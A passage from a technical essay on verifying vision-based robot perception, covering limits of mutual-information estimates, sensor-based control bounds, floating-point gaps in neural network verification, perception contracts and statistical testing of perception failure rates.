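A stronger probe reduces the third loss. Choi and colleagues found that, in a 24-layer speech model, a linear probe's estimate of word information peaked in the middle layers. Information cannot increase from one layer to the next, so the middle layers must have made the word information easier for the linear probe to extract. When they trained the remaining layers together with the probe, the estimates were higher. For the cooking robot, engineers could train a strong probe directly on the colour images. A high score would show that the images contain the information the task needs, but a low score could still mean that the probe was too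 weak.

### Infinite information

Requiring the encoder to keep enough information about its whole input, $I(X;Z) \ge \tau$, is not a reliable way to avoid choosing a task variable, because deterministic networks with continuous inputs often meet this requirement however large $\tau$ is. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that $I(X;Z)$ is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the network uses certain common activation functions, including the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0.

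*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) gives a short proof that the information is infinite. If we divide the possible outputs into $n$ equally likely bins, the input determines the bin exactly, so it provides $\log_2 n$ bits about the output, and $n$ can be as large as we like. Therefore, even the earlier encoder $E(x) = x/1{,}000{,}000$ passes every threshold.

The information can be finite in other cases. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove that it is finite for ordinary ReLU networks under some continuous input distributions. It is also always finite on a digital computer, which can represent only finitely many values. But a finite value may be no more useful. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* shows that with discrete inputs and activation functions like the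 sigmoid, the information does not depend on the weights, so it cannot be used to tell a good encoder from a bad one.

When $Y$ is a class label, $I(Y;Z)$ is at most $H(Y)$, so it stays finite. It still doesn't depend on the distance between representations, because any one-to-one transformation of $Z$ leaves it unchanged, as Amjad and Geiger point out.

Adding noise to the representation fixes both problems. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001. An encoder that outputs $x$ unchanged keeps about 7.9 bits of information about $x$, while one that outputs $x/1{,}000{,}000$ keeps less than a ten-millionth of a bit. The noise plays a similar role to $\varepsilon$ in the separation property, and engineers have to choose its size in the same way.

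Estimating the information from samples is still hard because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) therefore compress the data first. They also prove that a linear compression with the lowest possible reconstruction error can discard all the information about the label.

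### How much a sample can guarantee

Suppose a method takes $N$ independent samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that for $N \ge 50$ the returned value is, with at least 96% probability, no more than

$$2\ln N + 5$$

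nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The guarantee therefore grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

The reason is the birthday paradox. If $N$ samples all differ, they could come from a source with infinitely many values, or from one with only about $N^2$ equally likely values, where repeats would still be uncommon. A method that has to be correct for every distribution must allow for the smaller source. Its entropy is $\ln N^2 = 2\ln N$, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. Assumptions about the distribution can avoid this limit, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions.

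With a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples, so the limit matters when the task variable contains a lot of information, such as the positions of everything in a scene. It hardly matters for the cooking robot, because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit and the limit is 18 bits with only 50 samples. Even the distance to an obstacle up to 60 metres away, rounded to the nearest centimetre, has an entropy of at most 12.6 bits.

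A useful guarantee for a yes-or-no label still takes a lot of data. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives explicit intervals for variables with few possible values. If both the label and the probe's answer are yes or no, the paper's simplest formula gives a 95% interval of ±0.40 bits for 10,000 independent samples and ±0.06 bits for a million. A tighter version adapts to the data. Successive frames of one recording are not independent, so four wax recordings are far too few.

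### The best any controller could do

Even an exact measurement of information would not show whether the robot has enough of it for its task. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, convert information into a limit on performance. Consider a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1. Let $R_0$ be the best expected reward without a sensor, and $I(O;S)$ the information, in nats, that a sensor reading $O$ provides about the state $S$. The best expected reward with the sensor, $R^*$, satisfies

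$$R^* \ln\frac{R^*}{R_0} + (1-R^*)\ln\frac{1-R^*}{1-R_0} \;\le\; I(O;S).$$

No controller, regardless of its size or training, can achieve an expected reward above the largest $R^*$ that satisfies this inequality. Suppose the rice bottle is equally likely to be full or empty, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for pouring when it is empty or holding still when it is full. Without a sensor, the best expected reward is 0.5. A sensor that provides 0.1 bits about the bottle can raise it to at most 0.68.

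For longer tasks, the method applies the inequality backwards from the last step. The paper's simplest example is a row of five cells with the goal in cell 3 and lava in cell 5. The robot starts in any of the first four cells with equal probability and stays put once it reaches the goal or the lava. At each of five time steps it earns 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. Moving left from cell 1 has no effect, so a robot without a sensor can always reach the goal by moving left, right and right:

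| Start | Cells occupied without a sensor | Reward | Reward if the robot knows its cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 (goal) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Average | | 3.425 | 4.1 |

Majumdar and colleagues calculate that a robot whose sensor reports a random cell can earn an average reward of at most 3.5, slightly more than the 3.425 that the fixed plan earns. A test that requires a minimum amount of information would reject this sensor, although the robot reaches the goal every time without using it. Perfect knowledge of the starting cell would add only 0.675 to the average reward.

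The method can also prove that a sensor is inadequate. In another example, a robot chooses one of ten paths past six randomly placed pillars. With a depth sensor that measures along five rays, no controller can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time (with 95% confidence). A trained network with a 50-ray sensor avoided collisions about 86% of the time. If the task requires 85%, engineers can rule out the five-ray sensor without training any controllers for it.

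For longer tasks, the limit can be too loose. It calculates the sensor's information as if the robot followed a fixed plan, so the possible states spread out and each reading seems to reveal a lot. A good controller keeps the state within a narrow range, where the same noisy reading reveals less. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) accounts for this by working with costs instead of rewards. A low cost requires a narrow range of states, which limits the sensor's information, and that limit sets a minimum cost. The paper's lower bound is the cost that equals the minimum it implies.

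In a simulation of a car following a figure of eight using noisy position readings, the new bound was about 10% of a practical controller's cost at low noise, while the version based on a fixed plan was negative and so gave no information. On a simple linear problem with a known optimum, the new bound reached more than 80% of the optimal cost when the sensor was very noisy.

Neither method can use the probe's result for the wax, because proving a limit on performance requires an upper bound on information and a probe provides a lower bound. To calculate an upper bound, Majumdar and colleagues need the probability of each reading in each state, and Pacelli and Theodorou assume a known sensor function with Gaussian noise. Such models exist for range finders, but nobody has one for colour images of melting wax.

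## From a verified model to a deployed sensor

The proofs in the earlier cases are about mathematical models. The network computes with exact numbers, and its images come from a formula, a generator or an altered recording. Such a proof applies to a working device only if four premises hold:

- the device's arithmetic gives the same results as the arithmetic in the proof, or results within a known distance of them;
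- the sensor model covers everything the real lens and electronics can produce, including noise;
- the verified ranges cover the conditions in which the device will operate;
- the device runs the verified network, with the same weights and preprocessing.

Engineers can check the first and last by analysing software and hardware. The other two are claims about the physical world, so evidence for them must come from measurements.

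### How rounding can merge two inputs

Most networks run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It cannot represent odd integers above $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again.

An invented encoder shows what this can do to information. For $x$ between 0 and 1, let

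$$E(x) = \max\big(0,\; \max(0,\, x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}\big).$$

In exact arithmetic $E(x) = x$, and a verifier would prove separation with $\varepsilon = \delta$. In 32-bit arithmetic the inner sum rounds to $2^{24}$ for every $x$, so the output is always 0 and every pair of inputs collides. 64-bit arithmetic would preserve $x$ to about eight decimal places.

Ordinary training rarely produces such extreme numbers. Suppose rounding never moves a representation by more than $\rho$. Two representations that are $\varepsilon$ apart in exact arithmetic are then at least $\varepsilon - 2\rho$ apart on the device, so a separation proof still guarantees that they differ if $\varepsilon > 2\rho$. An injectivity proof guarantees no minimum distance, so any rounding may invalidate it. The bound $\rho$ must hold for every input in the set, which measurements on test images cannot establish.

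### Proofs that rounding refuted

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked the results of MIPVerify, a verifier that uses mixed-integer encoding. They took images for which it had proved robustness, dimmed them until it could barely prove them robust, and then searched for tiny changes that altered the network's label. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same convolutions and found counterexamples to the verifier's results in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them.

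The slack in a verifier with looser bounds might absorb the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier whose code had been formally proved correct. It certifies an image if the winning score leads by more than the radius times a bound on how fast the lead can change. For three normally trained classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray also searched ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii and found none.

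Murray then tampered with the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer, much like the $2^{24}$ in the invented encoder. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard radius. At least 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier made at least 370 certificates (7.9%) false.

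Floating-point sums also depend on the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a digit classifier with a hidden switch that reacts to the order in which the computer adds one list of numbers. On one graphics processor, the network was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time. They tested ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN, on several networks with hidden switches. All ten missed a switch that reacts to numerical precision and the hardest of three switches that react to order, although none of the eight tested environments triggered that order switch.

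These networks were sabotaged, so they matter most to an engineer who receives an encoder from someone else. Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify without altering the weights, but they had to search for images right at the edge of what the verifier could prove.

### Making the proof match the computer

One remedy is to include rounding in the proof. Murray calculates how far the deployed outputs can drift from the exact ones anywhere within the radius, and requires the winning score to lead by that much more. The cost depends heavily on the task:

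| Classifier | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, rounding included | With high-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column shows a tighter bound, obtained using a 64-bit run of the same network. The method certifies nothing for 16-bit arithmetic and applies only to fully connected networks, whereas most vision encoders use convolution or attention.

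Another approach is to verify the program that computes the network. The function $x/(|x|+1)$ should never fall as $x$ rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops slightly when $x$ goes from 15 to about 15.000003. A software verifier can detect this because it reasons about the rounded operations. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

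Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes any numerical error. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that runs whole models in integers. It compares each component with a floating-point version on a fixed test input and checks that a second run gives an identical result. That comparison doesn't limit the difference on other inputs, so a proof about the floating-point version would not necessarily apply to the integer one. But as long as no number overflows, an integer network gives the same answer regardless of the order of addition, which makes it better suited to formal verification.

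The same caution applies to embedded devices, where engineers routinely convert a network to use numbers with fewer bits to save memory and power. According to *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), researchers mostly verify networks on ordinary computers and servers, and the guarantees no longer hold when the model moves to other hardware. The converted network is a different function, so it needs its own proof or a proved limit on how much its outputs differ from the original's.

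A cryptographic hash can confirm that the device holds the verified weights, but not how it computes with them. *TAO* (2025) is a protocol for checking a computation someone else has run. It accepts results that differ by no more than a tolerance for each operation, and it narrows any dispute down to a single operation. Some tolerances come from measured errors, so an accepted result is not necessarily within a proved bound. The verification competition reruns counterexamples in a fixed software environment, so its results don't establish what a device with other software would compute.

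### Perception contracts

Nobody can prove that a formula covers every image a camera will record. A perception contract avoids the problem by leaving images out of the proof. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map $M$ that assigns to each true state $s$ a set of acceptable perception outputs, with two requirements:

- **Conformance:** in every state and under all the stated conditions, the real perception system's output lies in $M(s)$.
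- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe if every output lies in $M(s)$, whichever outputs these are.

Correctness and conformance together imply that the real system is safe. Existing tools can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the physics, whereas conformance involves real images.

Suppose a car must brake at 20 metres or less and must not brake at 30 metres or more, and its controller brakes when the estimated distance is at most 25 metres. The contract requires an estimate of at most 25 when the true distance is 20 or less, and above 25 when it is 30 or more. Any estimate is allowed for true distances between 20 and 30. Overestimating by 15 metres is harmless at 60 metres, but at 18 metres it would keep the car from braking. The estimates allowed at 20 metres and at 30 metres don't overlap, so a conforming network cannot give obstacles at those two distances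 the same representation. Without the rule against needless braking, a network that always reported 0 would conform, just as a blind controller could pass the braking proofs.

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) derive the tolerable error from the safety requirement. They fit the centre of each set of allowed outputs to labelled images, then compute the largest set around that centre for which the vehicle stays safe. They applied this to a lane-keeping car, whose perception network reads images of 512 by 256 pixels, and to a robot that drives along rows of maize. In some regions of the state space, more than 90% of outputs fell inside the set, with at least 90% confidence. Agreement was poor in some of the safest states, such as when the car was in the centre of its lane, pointing straight ahead.

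Li and colleagues studied a landing system that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images over the last 2.3 kilometres. Their program fitted a contract to simulated images, removed lighting conditions that prevented a proof, and repeated this 12 times. In one of the removed regions, ambient light was nearly normal but sun glare hid the runway markings. Under the remaining conditions, 92.4% of 40,000 samples conformed to the contract. All 30 simulated landings under these conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 outside them were unsafe.

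The theorem applies only if every output satisfies the contract. In the 30 safe landings, 410 of 30,000 outputs (1.4%) broke it, an average of about 14 per landing, and a single violation is enough to leave a landing outside the proof. The aircraft presumably landed safely anyway because a brief error has little time to push it off course, but the contract doesn't account for how long an error lasts.

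In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learn a reversed contract, which maps each perception output to a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter whose controller used these sets landed safely on a pad, while the same kind of controller failed without them. The sets of possible states in Miao and colleagues' driving system are also reversed contracts. In both cases, the controller allows for the ambiguity in the representation.

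### Three thousand images without a failure

Since testing conformance gives a failure rate instead of a proof, the size of the sample matters. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 independent images and the perception network fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper limit is the $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

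The failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, that still allows 72 failures an hour. (The more general formula that Li and colleagues use also works when there are some failures, but here it would give only 2.2%.)

The limit holds only for the distribution that the engineers sampled. If 30 of the 3,000 images show rain, the limit for rainy images alone is about 9.5%, and if none do, the sample gives no limit for rainy images. The limit also requires the images to be independent, which is a strong requirement because 3,000 consecutive frames may show little more than one stretch of road.

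Separation is a property of pairs of images. The 3,000 images form about 4.5 million pairs, but at most 1,500 pairs can be chosen without reusing an image, so finding no collisions limits the collision rate to about 0.2% of random pairs. Even this limit may be of little use, because two random road images usually differ in many ways, while the dangerous collisions are between scenes that differ only in the obstacle.

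Combining such a limit with a proof is possible but requires a lot of testing. Suppose a verifier has proved that a car stops safely if every distance estimate is within 2 metres of the truth, and tests show that the rate of larger errors is at most 0.1%. If that rate applies at every stage of a three-second manoeuvre with 60 images, the chance of at least one larger error is at most 6%. Showing that this chance is at most one in a million would take about 180 million samples without a failure.

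Testing 3,000 complete manoeuvres without a crash would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of a crash per manoeuvre and need no proof. But combining a proof with tests on images lets engineers collect the images without risking a crash and reuse them after changing the controller, as long as the new controller tolerates the same errors.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address whether a safety guarantee carries over to a new environment. They first use recorded runs to put a confidence interval around the probability of each perception error. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour, $1-\beta$, that is consistent with all the intervals. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability, $1-\gamma$, that its error rates lie inside the old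 intervals. They conclude with confidence $1-\gamma$ that the system behaves safely with probability at least $1-\beta$. Wider intervals cover more environments but give a weaker safety guarantee. In fog, for example, $\gamma$ might rise close to 1, in which case the old proof would no longer be relevant.

### VISION-SLS

The methods above take the perception network as given. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, train part of it to keep what the controller needs. Their encoder $E$ passes each camera image through DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and then through a learned projection that reduces the output to a few numbers. A matrix $C$ predicts those numbers from the physical state $s$. For an image $y$ taken in state $s$, training minimises

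$$\|E(y) - Cs\| - \lambda\,\sigma_{\min},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive weight and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how well a sequence of predicted measurements determines the state.

The second term matters because a single measurement doesn't have to determine the whole state. Suppose the state is a position $q$ and a constant speed $v$, and the reduced measurement contains only the position. States with the same position but different speeds then have the same representation. But a second measurement 0.1 seconds later gives $q + 0.1v$, and the two together determine both $q$ and $v$. The matrix that maps $(q,v)$ to the two measurements has a smallest singular value of about 0.07. If the measurement contained only the speed, this value would be 0, and the two measurements would not determine the position.

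The term concerns the predictions $Cs$, not the images. If an image doesn't reveal the state, $E(y)$ will miss its prediction, so the researchers fit a limit $b(s)$ on the error that varies with the state. Where the limit holds, two states can have the same reduced measurement only if

$$\|Cs - Cs'\| \le b(s) + b(s').$$

This is the one-copy argument with a fitted limit instead of a proved one. The controller keeps a safety margin that covers every error up to $b(s)$. In a simulated car park with a nearly opaque patch over the camera's view, the controller steered around the patch, where $b(s)$ was large.

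The guarantee holds only when the error stays within the limit $b$. With 50 calibration points, the limit covered the error in 91.4% of 500 random test states. With 500 points it covered 99%, and using 1,500 points did not improve this further. A plan for the car has 30 steps, so even a 1% miss rate could affect many runs. In 750 simulated runs, the car reached its goal in 98.5% and violated a constraint in 1.6%. A controller that planned as if its measurements were perfect violated a constraint in 6.5% of runs.

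In hardware tests, a small wheeled robot avoided the furniture in an office in all three runs. By the earlier formula, three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Leeman and colleagues say the limit is most reliable near its calibration data, and that a new environment requires refitting $b$ but not retraining the encoder.

### Collisions in large encoders

The version of DINOv2 that drives the simulated car has about 1.1 billion parameters, roughly 12,000 times as many as the wildfire detector. Its input is an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, compared with 1,250 for the detector. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, and the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters.

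Some properties can be certified even for very large models. Murray notes that researchers have applied certification based on Lipschitz constants to models with billions of parameters. But those constants are upper limits on how much the output can change, and proving separation requires a lower limit.

Engineers can refute separation without a verifier by computing the representations of many labelled images and looking for the closest pairs with different task values. The clearest collisions in full-size systems are Cakiroglu and colleagues' image pairs, which become identical during resizing. Any encoder after that step gives both images the same representation, however large it is.

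Learned layers can also produce near-collisions, as with the block in the maze, and rounding in the deployed network's arithmetic can turn these into exact collisions. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many AI accelerators use, stores 1.000 and 1.003 as the same number, so the small differences between the paired maze scenes could disappear.

None of this shows how often natural images collide in an encoder like DINOv2. Shahgir and colleagues found that vision-language models often fail to use shape information that their representations still contain, so a model's wrong answers are poor evidence of collisions.

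### Do small proofs say anything about large networks?

A proof about a small network can reveal a cause of failure that doesn't depend on the network's size. For example, no controller that sees only the representation can compensate for the unstable hidden coordinate, and no decision rule can resolve the three-state conflict. Small networks also provide counterexamples, such as a blurred fire that scores below the alarm threshold, which engineers can recreate and test on a larger detector. If the sensor or preprocessing loses the information, the result applies to a larger encoder without further testing.

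By contrast, no general theorem extends a positive result, such as a separation proof, from a small network to a larger one trained for the same task, because the larger one may rely on other features of the image. Even retraining a network of the same size with a new random seed can change its certified robustness considerably. A skeptic can therefore reasonably treat a proof about a 90,000-parameter network as evidence about that network alone.

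By the one-copy argument, a positive result for the small network carries over to the large one if a function with a known limit on its rate of change can recover the small network's output from the large network's output with a small enough error. But proving that the error is small enough for every input requires verifying the large network after all.

Engineers can avoid this by running both networks and passing both outputs to the controller. The combined representation keeps inputs at least as far apart as the small network does, whatever the large one discards, so the large network no longer has to be verified for that property. The proof still depends on the four premises, and the controller may still ignore the small network's output.
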